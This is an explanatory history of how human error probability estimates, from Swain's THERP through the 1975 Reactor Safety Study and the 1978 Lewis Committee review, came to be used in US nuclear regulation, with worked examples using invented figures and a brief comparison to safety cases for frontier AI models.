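# How human reliability analysis won acceptance in US nuclear regulation

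## What an operator error estimate is and who has to accept it

Human reliability analysis (HRA) identifies, models and quantifies human failures that matter to a system's safety. It grew out of work on the reliability of US nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s, and most of its methods now serve the nuclear power industry. In that industry, an HRA supplies one part of a larger model, the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the probabilities of equipment failures, human failures and the events that start accidents to estimate how often accidents will happen. An HRA usually produces a human error probability (HEP), such as a 0.01 chance that control room operators fail to start a pump when the plant needs it.

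In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses US reactors, refused to rely on the first reactor risk study that used operator error estimates. Today the NRC routinely uses them in its decisions. The early trouble was due to a shortage of data. Boring (2012) points out in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* that data on how people perform in rare and severe nuclear events are scarce, so analysts have often had to rely on expert judgement. An operator error estimate is therefore partly an opinion about how people will behave in a situation that few of them have ever faced, and somebody has to decide whether to act on it.

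### A small accident sequence

Suppose a reactor loses its normal supply of cooling water. An emergency pump should start by itself. If it does not, an operator has to start a backup pump by hand, and if the backup delivers no water either, the core overheats and is damaged. Analysts call the loss of cooling water the initiating event, and they call each path from there to a safe or damaged core an accident sequence.

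The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a web page for general readers, explains the two kinds of diagram that organise the calculation. An event tree starts from the initiating event and branches at each system that has to respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. A fault tree starts from one of those failures and works backwards to its causes. In the example, the fault tree shows that the backup can fail because the operator does not start the pump or because the pump breaks down.

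Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, an NRC training course, teach analysts to multiply the probabilities of two failures when both must occur and to add them when either is enough. Addition is an approximation that works when the probabilities are small, and multiplication needs more care for reasons explained below under dependence. In an example with invented figures, the initiating event happens once in ten years, the emergency pump fails once in 100 demands, the backup pump breaks down 3 times in 1,000, and the operator's HEP is 0.01. The backup is then unavailable with probability 0.01 + 0.003 = 0.013, and the whole sequence has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.013, or 13 per million reactor-years.

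A real plant has a great many sequences. The sum of the frequencies of all those that end in a damaged core is the core damage frequency (CDF), the most common summary of a plant's risk. If every other sequence at this imaginary plant together contributes 40 per million reactor-years, the effect of the operator's HEP looks like this:

| Operator's HEP | Chance that the backup is unavailable | This sequence, per million reactor-years | CDF, per million reactor-years |
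|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 4 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 13 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 0.103 | 103 | 143 |

Increasing the HEP tenfold from 0.01 makes the sequence almost eight times as frequent and raises the plant's CDF above 100 per million reactor-years, near where the NRC later set one of its risk thresholds. Decreasing it tenfold reduces the CDF by only about a sixth, because the backup pump still fails as often as before and the other sequences have not changed. An analyst who sets the HEP too low may therefore badly understate the plant's risk, while an error of the same factor in the other direction overstates it only a little.

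### What goes into the number

The operator's failure to start the backup is a human failure event, an entry in the risk model for when people fail to do something the plant needs, or do it wrongly. The entry records the effect on the plant and not the psychological cause, so an operator who misreads a gauge, one who follows the wrong procedure and one who reaches for the wrong switch all produce the same event. Analysts distinguish errors of omission, where someone leaves out a required action, from errors of commission, where someone does the wrong thing or something nobody asked for. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, published in 2013, excludes malevolent behaviour from its definition of human error, so the analysis does not cover an operator who sabotages the pump.

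Kelly and Boring put ordinary performance at between one error in 100 attempts and one in 1,000. Exceptionally good performance may reach one in 10,000 or even one in 100,000, and poor performance means one in ten or worse. People are much less reliable than hardware on these figures, and the two instructors warn that regulation creates a temptation to set the estimates unrealistically low. Analysts rarely work out every HEP in detail. They can first insert a deliberately pessimistic value, such as 0.5, and see whether the plant's risk changes. In the example, the sequence's frequency would jump to about 500 per million reactor-years, so the operator's action would deserve a proper study.

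That study looks at performance shaping factors, the conditions that raise or lower an error probability. Some are personal, such as skill or stress, and others are situational, such as noise, the layout of the controls or the minutes available before the core overheats. In many methods the analyst starts from a basic HEP and applies a multiplier for each factor. Analysts using the first formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), already adjusted their figures for such conditions. Specialists have never agreed on which factors to include. Boring counts methods that use a single factor, usually time, and others that use as many as 50; under a 2005 guide to good practice, analysts should consider at least 15. Two competent analysts using different methods can therefore describe the same control room differently before either has estimated a probability.

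Dependence is the degree to which one human failure makes a later one more likely. Kelly and Boring work through a case in which operators must fail to close two valves. The first failure has a probability of 0.01 and the second, given the first, 0.5, so both fail 5 times in 1,000. If the analyst had treated the failures as independent and given the second valve 0.01 as well, the answer would have been one in 10,000, fifty times lower. The same issue arises in any long chain of safeguards. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, gives the example of a loss of cooling water in which any one of five systems could save the core. The systems' failure probabilities range from 12 to 95 percent, but the product of all five is about 0.3 percent. That product is right only if each figure already allows for the failures before it, because one misunderstanding in the control room could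 lead the crew to neglect several systems at once.

The last basic idea is recovery, which means restoring a function after something or someone has failed, whether or not the cause is fixed. For example, a supervisor might notice that the water level is falling and start the backup that the operator forgot. If the supervisor catches nine such lapses in ten, the effective HEP drops from 0.01 to 0.001 and the plant moves up to the first row of the table. But the supervisor sits in the same room and reads the same displays, so the two may share a mistaken picture of the accident. If the supervisor then catches only half of the lapses, the HEP falls only to 0.005. Much of the argument over any HRA is about how much credit the analyst has claimed for recovery.

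Analysts attach a range to their estimates, often by multiplying and dividing the middle value by an error factor. In an example from the same NRC course, an HEP of 0.001 with an error factor of 5 has a range of 0.0002 to 0.005, so the top is 25 times the bottom. The tenfold changes in the table are not unusual by that standard.

### Regulation without error probabilities

Before 1975 the US regulator did not need operator error estimates. It licensed reactors by fixed design rules, an approach engineers call deterministic. The regulator named a set of accidents that a plant had to withstand, including the complete break of the largest pipe carrying reactor coolant. The applicant then showed by calculation that the safety systems would cope with a margin to spare, even if a component failed. Nobody had to estimate how often such a pipe breaks or how often an operator errs. The rules dealt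 with operators through examinations, written procedures and equipment that started automatically.

Likelihood did enter this system indirectly. The NRC concedes in its glossary that the choice of accidents rests on judgements of probability that the deterministic approach does not quantify. Some of those judgements were poor guides to risk. A large pipe break had once seemed the most severe accident that a plant must be designed for, but risk assessments later showed that other events, such as a long loss of all alternating current power, are far more frequent and can end as badly. The system was also weak on human failure. Kelly and Boring cite a 1985 NRC study of events in which safety systems had lost their function, and conclude from it that human error contributes 50 to 70 percent of the risk at nuclear plants. A share of past incidents is not quite the same as a share of calculated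 risk, but a figure anywhere near that size makes it hard to defend a risk model that omits human error.

The design rules survived, and the NRC's technical requirements still generally take the form of traditional engineering practices such as safety margins, according to its public fact sheet *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Because the agency could already license a reactor without error probabilities, the burden of proof fell on the people who wanted to use those probabilities.

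### The parties

Until January 1975 the regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also promoted nuclear power. Congress separated the two jobs in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's staff of engineers and lawyers reviews applications and writes guidance, while its commissioners, whom the President appoints, set policy. The staff and the commissioners can disagree about an estimate.

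The licensee, the company that holds the licence to operate a plant, knows the plant best, usually pays for the risk assessment and has the most to gain from a low estimate. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is a standing group of independent experts that Congress wrote into law in 1957. It reviews safety questions and advises the commissioners, who may disregard its advice but must do so publicly. Congress passes the statutes, controls the agency's budget and can call the commissioners to a hearing. Its members therefore have considerable influence over what the agency is willing to rely on, although they do not review error probabilities themselves.

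Industry bodies have had more influence on the acceptance of error estimates than their formal role suggests. Boring traces one family of HRA methods to NRC sponsorship and another to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity companies' research organisation. Two engineering societies, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society, issue the standard for PRA. The NRC based its glossary definitions of human error, human failure event and human reliability analysis on that standard, so by 2013 the regulator and the companies it regulates at least used the same definitions when they disagreed.

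### Four levels of acceptance

To say that a regulator "accepts" an operator error estimate can mean several things, and much of the history becomes confusing if they run together. Four levels are enough to keep them apart:

1. A research result. Specialists publish the estimate and argue about it, and no regulatory decision turns on it.
2. A basis for comparing options. The regulator uses the estimate to rank designs, procedures or safety problems without trusting its absolute size.
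3. One input to a decision. The size of the estimate counts, and the regulator weighs it together with safety margins, layers of protection and monitoring.
4. An input the regulator examines only by exception. The regulator relies on the way in which the estimate came about, and opens up the analysis itself only when something gives it cause.

The second level is less safe than it looks, because an error in the HEP can change how the options rank. The usual defence is that such an error affects all the options alike and so drops out of the comparison, but this is true only where the options rely on the operators to a similar extent. Suppose the licensee of the imaginary plant can afford either a perfectly reliable automatic starter for the backup pump or a better emergency pump that fails half as often. With an HEP of 0.01, the starter cuts the frequency of the sequence to 3 per million reactor-years,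 and the better pump cuts it only to 6.5. With an HEP of 0.001, the starter still gives 3, but the better pump gives 2 and becomes the wiser purchase.

The third level corresponds to what the NRC calls a risk-informed decision. A risk-based decision, by contrast, would rest on the results of the risk assessment alone, and the NRC says that its commissioners do not endorse this approach because the uncertainties are too great. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, accordingly describe PRA as a "decision-support tool". At the fourth level, the regulator trusts the people and procedures behind the number rather than the number itself, which can still be quite uncertain. The level also depends on how an estimate is used, so the same HEP may be at the fourth level in a routine maintenance question and at the second in a dispute over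 a new design.

### Three kinds of claim about AI models

Developers of AI models have begun to face a similar problem of acceptance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers support major decisions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It describes three arguments such a case could make. An inability claim is that the model lacks the capability to cause a given harm. A containment claim is that the safeguards around the model would prevent the harm whatever the model tried to do. A propensity claim is that the model is unlikely to behave harmfully even where it could. The propensity claim is the one that resembles an operator error estimate. The operator at the imaginary plant can leave the backup pump switched off, and no barrier prevents this; the HEP expresses how likely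 it is under the conditions of the accident. Both estimates concern conduct that is possible but uncommon, that varies with circumstances, and that analysts can seldom observe in the situations that matter most.

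## How the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated operator error

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), began the Reactor Safety Study, the first full study of how likely a serious reactor accident was and how much it would harm the public. Engineers usually call it WASH-1400, after its report number, or the Rasmussen report, after its director, Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) reports that 60 people worked on the project for three years, at a cost of about four million dollars. The NRC inherited the work and published the final report in October 1975.

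### Why the AEC wanted probabilities

In 1957 a Brookhaven National Laboratory study, WASH-740, estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The AEC polled experts, who put the likelihood at about one in a million per reactor-year. But the agency admitted that nobody knew the true figure, so it had no credible probability to set against the death toll. The NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that WASH-740 became favourite reading for opponents of nuclear power.

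Early attempts to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster had gone badly. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, describes one at the Hanford reactors, which made plutonium for weapons. In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric, the contractor there, proposed calculating the probability from the chain of small malfunctions and mistakes that would lead to a disaster. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures, because neither its statisticians nor its engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics.

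The AEC tried again in 1965, when Brookhaven updated WASH-740 and found worse consequences because reactors had become larger. One contractor calculated from sparse operating data that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation, which would allow up to two accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which combined data with judgement, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion. The regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

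The AEC did not need to estimate the probability of a severe accident as long as it trusted the containment, the strong building around a reactor, to hold in the radioactivity from any accident. In 1966, experts reviewing two large new plants realised that a molten core might break through the containment. According to Alvin Weinberg, who then directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the industry could no longer argue that the worst accident would do no harm and had to argue that it was extremely improbable.

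Outside pressure also pushed the AEC toward a new study. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the unpublished update of WASH-740, and the AEC refused but promised a new study. In 1971 a federal court ordered the agency to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews, and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted more than judgement to justify leaving out the most severe accidents. A lawyer for antinuclear groups later threatened to sue for the update, which contained a worst case of perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC's general manager hoped that Rasmussen's study would bury WASH-740, while Saul Levine, the AEC official who ran the project day to day, thought that risk assessment could help regulators settle difficult technical questions.

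Stephen Hanauer, the AEC technical adviser who interviewed Rasmussen in March 1972, wanted the study but doubted that anyone could do it. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wrote. He had earlier given three reasons for distrusting accident probabilities: analysts might overlook ways for a plant to fail, their models might not match real accidents, and they might lack adequate failure rates. In a dispute over reactors that fail to shut down when they should, General Electric had put the chance of such an event at less than one in 400 trillion. An outside consultant, who allowed for a single defect that disables every backup at once, thought that shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 demands. Hanauer had told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". He went ahead with Rasmussen anyway, because a study of consequences alone would have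 repeated WASH-740.

James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, cared less about the method than about its possible results. He did not want Rasmussen to study consequences until the probabilities were convincing. He gave way only in May 1973, after Rasmussen presented a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. The commissioners approved the full study on the basis of this reassuring estimate, which Wellock calls more judgement than method, since Rasmussen had yet to do much of the fault tree work.

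The study's draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year. The largest contributions came from seemingly minor events, including small pipe breaks, human error and single causes that disable several systems at once. These results were less reassuring than Rasmussen's sponsors had expected, which is some evidence that his team did not simply produce the answer they wanted.

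### Error rates from weapons work

The method for estimating human error, THERP, came from Alan Swain, a specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. He worked at Sandia, a New Mexico laboratory that developed nuclear weapons for the AEC. Swain introduced THERP at a Human Factors Society symposium in November 1962, and *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963) described it more fully. Sandia had applied the same general procedure to a nuclear weapon system about ten years earlier. Swain published only invented examples because the real applications were secret.

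In its original form, THERP had five steps. The analyst defined the system failure, listed everything people did that could affect it, predicted an error rate for each operation, worked out how the errors would affect the system, and recommended changes. The analyst then repeated the calculation until the remaining risk was acceptable. Swain saw nothing basically new in this, since reliability engineers already did the same for hardware.

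The third step, estimating error rates, was the hard one. Swain relied on test data where he had them and otherwise on a "data store" compiled by the American Institute for Research. Its compilers split each action into what a person perceives, decides and does, and assigned a success probability to each relevant feature of the equipment or task. Swain's example is a radio operator who reads an unfamiliar five-digit number to a pilot. The length of the number has a success probability of 0.9992, its legibility 0.9999 and its small print 0.9994. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.9985 that the operator reads the number correctly. Similar figures give 0.9994 for speaking it correctly, so the probability of doing both is 0.9979, an error rate of about 0.002.

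These figures are less certain than their precision suggests. Most came from laboratory experiments, and the compilers had multiplied the error rates by about 0.008 to represent work in the field. They made so large a reduction because university psychologists often make their tasks error-prone on purpose, so that a small number of subjects will produce a measurable difference. Swain thought that error rates in ordinary operations were often at least 100 times lower. But if 0.008 was wrong, all the figures corrected this way were wrong in the same direction.

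Swain called the prediction of human behaviour an art as well as a science and wrote that nobody had done nearly enough validation. When Sandia compared predictions with actual error rates in some factory assembly and inspection jobs, the two differed by a factor of three or four at most, and the laboratory claimed accuracy only to within a factor of five. That is respectable for routine factory work but is little guide to accuracy in an emergency, and Swain warned that accuracy could deteriorate grossly under high stress. He defended making the estimates because he thought the alternatives were worse. If human factors specialists declined to estimate error rates, engineers with no training in the subject would guess them or carry on with calculations that assumed people never failed.

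Swain had already noticed that people do not fail independently. If a second operator monitors one whose error rate is 0.002, squaring that rate gives a 4 in a million chance that the first errs and the second misses it. But this assumes that the monitor is as accurate as the operator and unaffected by him. Swain suspected that a monitor tends to assume a colleague has done the job correctly. From studies of industrial inspectors, he took a 15 percent chance that the monitor would miss the error, which raised the combined probability to 0.0003, 75 times the squared figure.

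Swain multiplied *P*, the probability that an error occurs, by *F*, the probability that the error then makes the system fail, to get the probability of failure on each attempt. If people perform the operation *n* times and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one failure is *Q* = 1 − (1 − *FP*)^*n*. An error with *P* = 0.002 and *F* = 0.1 causes a failure about twice in 10,000 attempts, but over 100 attempts *Q* is about 0.02. Swain ranked operations by *Q* so that designers would deal first with the errors most likely to cause a failure, which were not always the most frequent ones. This use of the estimates to compare options was the second of the four levels of acceptance described earlier. Swain also cautioned that operators were only part of the problem. Another specialist had found that in some missile systems, discrepancies due to missing equipment, bad procedures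 or poor organisation were almost eight times as numerous as the operators' own errors.

During the 1960s Swain and his colleagues built up the Sandia Human Error Rate Bank, mainly to support the reliability of weapons assembly. Boring notes that human factors specialists usually collected data to improve one particular design. Swain, less conventionally, applied results from one setting to another. In 1969 he discussed using THERP in nuclear power with Jens Rasmussen of the Risø laboratory in Denmark (not the Rasmussen who directed the American study). A few years later Swain adapted the technique for WASH-1400.

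### Operator error in WASH-1400

Swain's analysis appears in a short section of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975), a technical appendix to the report that also gives failure rates for pumps, valves and pipes. It covers seven performance shaping factors: stress, the design of controls and displays, training and practice, written instructions, the coupling of one action to another (later called dependence), feedback from displays, and the presence of other people who might catch a mistake.

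The appendix also contains a worked example about the control panel switches for a set of motor-operated valves. A tree diagram breaks down the chance that the crew will not complete one step of a procedure in time. One branch covers three people taking no action until an alarm sounds, and another covers the two minutes after the alarm. The example shows how the analysts approached a control room emergency by dividing it into pieces for which they could propose a probability and then recombining them.

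Rasmussen's team gave each failure rate a range of values with a probability distribution, and argued that a risk assessment needs results accurate only to about an order of magnitude. This allowed the team to use data too uncertain for an ordinary reliability study. The argument is reasonable for a total made up of many inputs whose errors partly cancel. It is weaker for a single important operator action, and weaker still if the analysts were too optimistic about all the operators.

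The team compared its component failure rates with incident reports from working reactors. It had no comparable records for correcting its estimates of operator error in a severe accident, because US commercial plants of the kind it studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel.

### THERP step by step

Later analysts learned a considerably fuller version of THERP than the one in WASH-1400. It comes from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which appeared as a draft in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, and in its final edition in 1983. The 1975 study had one table of general error rates, while the handbook has separate tables for reading displays, operating valves, following written procedures, checking other people's work and many other tasks. The order of work is easiest to follow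 in Bell and Swain's companion guide, *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (1983). The imaginary plant from the previous section, where an operator has to start a backup pump by hand, can illustrate the procedure, again with invented figures.

The work begins with a task analysis. The analyst visits the plant, reads the procedures and talks or walks through them with the staff. The analyst then divides the job into single actions and identifies how each could go wrong. To start the pump, the operator must notice that the water level is falling, find the right switch and turn it. The analyst draws these actions as a small event tree. For simplicity, suppose only the choice of switch carries a significant risk of error.

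The next step is to find the nominal probability, which is the handbook's value for an error of that type before any allowance for local conditions. This example uses 0.003. The handbook derives most of these values from tasks outside nuclear plants that seemed to make similar demands on people, and it sets the uncertainty bounds by judgement. The values assume normal operation, an optimal level of stress, a reasonably comfortable control room and qualified staff with at least six months in the job.

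The first two of those assumptions don't hold in an accident, so the analyst adjusts the nominal value with performance shaping factors. If the stress of the emergency makes the error five times as likely, the probability rises from 0.003 to 0.015. Poor labelling or an unclear procedure might raise it further.

The last two steps, dependence and recovery, both apply when a second operator checks the first. If the second operator worked independently and missed 5 percent of errors, the chance that the first would make the error and the second would miss it would be 0.015 × 0.05 = 0.00075. But the two share displays and stress, much like the operator and supervisor in the previous section, so their errors are not independent. Swain and Guttmann define five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. At the high level, their formula sets the second operator's error probability halfway between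 its independent value and 1, or (1 + 0.05)/2 = 0.525. The joint probability is then 0.015 × 0.525, or about 0.0079.

| Step | Calculation | Human error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal value | | 0.003 |
| Stress | 0.003 × 5 | 0.015 |
| Checker, if independent | 0.015 × 0.05 | 0.00075 |
| Checker, under high dependence | 0.015 × 0.525 | 0.0079 |

The estimated probability of error is about ten times higher if the checker is highly dependent on the first operator than if the checker is independent, although the operators, the panel and the nominal value are the same. An independent checker catches 95 percent of the errors, and a highly dependent one catches a little under half. Assuming high dependence instead of independence raises the frequency of the accident sequence in the previous section from about 4 to about 11 per million reactor-years. To justify either figure, an analyst has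 to justify a judgement about how the two people influence each other.

Bell and Swain describe the process as iterative. After allowing for recovery, the analyst may vary the doubtful assumptions to see which ones matter, and then gives the probabilities to the engineers building the plant's risk model. The engineers may ask for a closer look at an action that dominates the result.

The handbook was weakest on mistakes in thinking. Most of its values concern people following rules or instructions, and it had little information on operators who misread the state of the plant and then correctly carry out the wrong action. The 1983 edition added models for the probability of a correct diagnosis, but Bell and Swain still listed the shortage of human performance models tested in nuclear plants among the main sources of uncertainty. In 1980 Swain and Guttmann had recommended their probabilities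 for judging the relative merits of equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". WASH-1400 had used such numbers five years earlier to calculate the absolute risk of reactors, but Swain, who invented the method, was still making a claim that belongs mainly at the second level of acceptance.

### What the public read

The separate executive summary was written in plain language, largely as questions and answers, for people outside the field, few of whom were likely to read an appendix on failure data. Its most conspicuous feature was a comparison of nuclear power with other dangers, which Ramey had added to the plan of the study. The idea went back to Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean who had argued in 1969 that the public would accept nuclear power if experts measured its risks and benefits against those of other technologies.

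The summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with other hazards. It put the average American's annual chance of death at 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million for lightning and 1 in 5 billion for reactor accidents. It estimated that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people, and that a reactor accident with 1,000 or more deaths was about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many people in an American town. The final estimate for a core melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said gave 100 reactors a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. The Commission expected no deaths in the most likely core melt accident.

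According to the notes, the charts of fatalities counted only people who would die soon after the accident, because there were no comparable data on delayed deaths from other disasters. A later table attributes about 170 additional cancers a year, most of them over a few decades, to an accident with a probability of one in a million. A note under the charts gives the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities as a factor of 5 in either direction.

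The Reactor Safety Study conceded that it could not prove it had considered every accident, and it left society to decide what risk was acceptable. But its charts compared deaths that insurers and statisticians had counted in air crashes with deaths that Rasmussen's team had calculated for an accident that had never happened, partly from judgements about how operators would behave. According to Wellock, this comparison drew some of the heaviest criticism of the study, and the NRC partly rejected the study in 1979. Only the last of the 21 answers mentions that the calculation allowed for operator error, in half a sentence between the failure rates of pumps and the likelihood of maintenance mistakes.

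## What the Lewis Committee rejected and what it kept

Congressional complaints about WASH-1400 centred on its executive summary. Morris Udall, chairman of the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs, held hearings on the study in June 1976. In March 1977 he asked the NRC to have a new summary written by a group that included outside critics, because he thought the existing one misled readers about how certain and comprehensive the conclusions were. The commissioners refused, replying that the summary represented its authors' views and that a second one by other people would not change that. They offered instead an independent review of the criticisms and of risk assessment in general. Udall accepted, but insisted that the reviewers explain what the study did and did not establish about reactor safety.

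In July 1977 the NRC set up the Risk Assessment Review Group, usually called the Lewis Committee after its chairman, Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) gives the members' backgrounds and reprints the letters about the group's creation. The commissioners wanted a mixture of critics, defenders and newcomers. Frank von Hippel, a research scientist at Princeton, had publicly criticised WASH-1400. Herbert Kouts had directed reactor safety research at the Atomic Energy Commission and then at the NRC. Walter Loewenstein worked for EPRI, the electricity companies' research organisation, and William Rowe for the Environmental Protection Agency. The other members were Robert Budnitz of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and Fredrik Zachariasen, a physicist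 at the California Institute of Technology.

The group was less independent than this list suggests. Saul Levine, who had managed WASH-1400 day to day, recruited Lewis and worked with him on the charter and membership. A month before the group reported, Budnitz became Levine's deputy at the NRC. Lewis kept Budnitz on, arguing that the group's overall balance mattered more than any one member's connections and that people with previous involvement in a subject could still be credible judges of it. Because of these ties, the group's criticisms of WASH-1400 deserve slightly more trust than its praise.

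### A sound method and unreliable numbers

The group reported in September 1978. It called WASH-1400 a conscientious and honest effort and wanted the NRC to use fault trees and event trees more widely. It could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had greatly understated their error bounds. The group thought the stated factor of 5 was too small but said it did not have time to work out a better figure.

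Lewis and colleagues could consistently accept the method while rejecting its numbers. They argued that fault trees and event trees cannot be fundamentally flawed because they simply implement logic. At the imaginary plant, the same two failures can disable the backup pump whether the operator's HEP is 0.001 or 0.1. An engineer can use the tree to find which failures matter while doubting every probability attached to it. The group objected to the data, statistics and simplifying assumptions that Rasmussen's team had put into the trees.

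The worst example involved the control rods that shut down a boiling water reactor. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the three failed independently, all of them would fail once in a trillion attempts. If instead a single cause disabled all three in 1 percent of the cases in which one failed, the answer was once in a million. The team had no way to choose between these figures, so it multiplied them and took the square root:

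√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or once in a billion.

The group wrote that the arbitrariness of taking the midpoint between the two figures on a logarithmic scale "boggles the mind". The lower figure was absurdly low, and nobody had shown that the true value lay at that midpoint. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times the published result. The two figures differed only in what they assumed about dependence, which causes the same difficulty when one operator checks another.

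There were other reasons to widen the error bounds. WASH-1400 had studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 more without adding uncertainty for the differences among them. The Lewis Committee was also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as WASH-1400 claimed.

Outside experts might have found many of these faults earlier if they had been able to check the work. The report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and to follow one calculation a reader had to go from the main report to one appendix and then another. Reviewers had little time between the draft and the final version, and a large share of the country's qualified people worked for the nuclear industry. Those who did comment often got a defensive answer. One reviewer told the group that his company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that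 34 remained in the final report. The team also defended fault trees with a chart of 50 predictions that agreed with observed failure rates to within a factor of 4. It did not mention that the predictions were for simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single component with a known record.

The group also blamed some of the critics. It complained that in reactor safety a "peer comment" had come to mean anything that anybody wrote to anybody, and that responsible comments were lost among the rest. It still considered peer review the best way to establish the credibility of such a complex study, and it found the review of WASH-1400 inadequate.

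### The human factors section

The total risk in WASH-1400 depended significantly on certain human error rates, so the group was surprised that few outside reviewers had commented on them. None of the group's own members had professional expertise in human factors, and the group relied heavily on the advice of others.

Lewis and colleagues distinguished four ways in which people affect an accident. People can operate safety equipment, by following a procedure or by improvising. They can aggravate the accident by making a mistake while following procedures. They can start an accident. And they can disable equipment without noticing, for example during maintenance, leaving it unavailable in a later accident. Event trees and fault trees can represent all four in principle, but the group thought it hard to make them detailed enough. Timing was a particular problem because an operator may have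 only a few minutes in which an action will help, and a diagram that branches into success and failure has no natural place for an action that comes late.

The data on human performance were weak. Reactors had not run for long enough to supply much relevant experience, nobody had collected it very well, and there had been little motivation to collect some kinds of data. Rasmussen's team had therefore taken many of its figures from outside the nuclear industry. Some critics objected, but the Lewis Committee defended the practice, arguing that experience with other highly complex systems run by well-trained people was "entirely relevant". That is a good argument for using data from an aircraft cockpit, for example, but a weaker one for using the laboratory experiments and weapons assembly from which Alan Swain had built up his error rates in the 1960s, since neither had much in common with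 a control room emergency.

The study team seems to have let experts supply a figure, and then put a range around it, where there were no suitable data or a tree was too difficult to draw in full. The group considered such subjective probabilities necessary and appropriate as long as the analysts labelled them and stated their limits. It pointed out that the final odds at a racetrack, which are also only opinions, agree remarkably well with the results over the long run. Bettors, however, see the results of thousands of races. The group warned that judgement could lead to major errors where nobody had any experience, and gave the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel as an example. It did not extend the warning to operators in a severe accident, although very few people had seen one.

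The group suspected that the human error estimates were wrong in both directions. It thought WASH-1400 had quite likely underrated the ability of operators and other staff to bring an accident under control, because an event tree cannot easily represent improvisation. That would make the calculated risk too high. The group also thought WASH-1400 might have overlooked some human errors with important consequences, which would make the calculated risk too low. The members admitted that they had no quantitative basis for the first view and no definite proof of the second, and they saw no easy way to balance one against the other.

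The only favourable evidence on the quality of the estimates came from several experts in the field whom the group consulted. They seemed to agree that the estimates were well done, considering the weak data and the difficult trees, but the group added that "a substantive review has not occurred". The group could not suggest any specific improvement to the method or say whether this part of the study was as accurate as WASH-1400 claimed for the whole. It recommended that the NRC systematically examine what better human data it needed and take account of a study that EPRI was already sponsoring.

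So three years after publication, nobody outside the project had properly examined the operator error estimates in WASH-1400. On the scale of acceptance set out earlier, they were still a research result, which specialists had hardly begun to debate. The group nevertheless complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation gave adequate priority to human error and the other seemingly minor events that dominated the study's results.

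### The valves at Browns Ferry

The group's best example of a misused probability came from a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975, the most serious accident at a US commercial reactor until then. A human error started the fire, which disabled several supposedly independent safety systems at once. The staff needed the reactor's relief valves to keep the pressure low. Seven of the eleven valves failed early and the other four after five and a half hours. That left a single pump, not designed for the job, to replace the water boiling away in the reactor. The staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

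Rasmussen's team wanted to know the probability that the last four valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor was boiling off water faster. The team used an exponential formula, which engineers often apply to parts that fail at random. With an average life of 5.5 hours, the probability that a valve has failed within *t* hours is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/5.5). At 5.5 hours this is 63 percent, so the team concluded that the valves had a 63 percent chance of failing earlier than they did.

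But the four valves failed because they had opened and closed so often that they emptied the shared tank of compressed air they ran on. The time of failure therefore depended on how much air the tank held and how fast the valves used it, not on chance. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to watching a car go 250 miles on a full tank of petrol, then using the same formula to predict a roughly one in seven chance that it will go 500 miles on the next tank.

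An analyst can make the same mistake with an operator. If the written procedure tells operators to leave the backup pump off, a crew that follows it will fail every time, so an HEP of 0.01 would be wrong. The figure makes sense only if whether the operator acts depends on something that varies from one occasion to the next, such as attention or workload. Otherwise the analyst has to find the cause, as the group did with the air tank.

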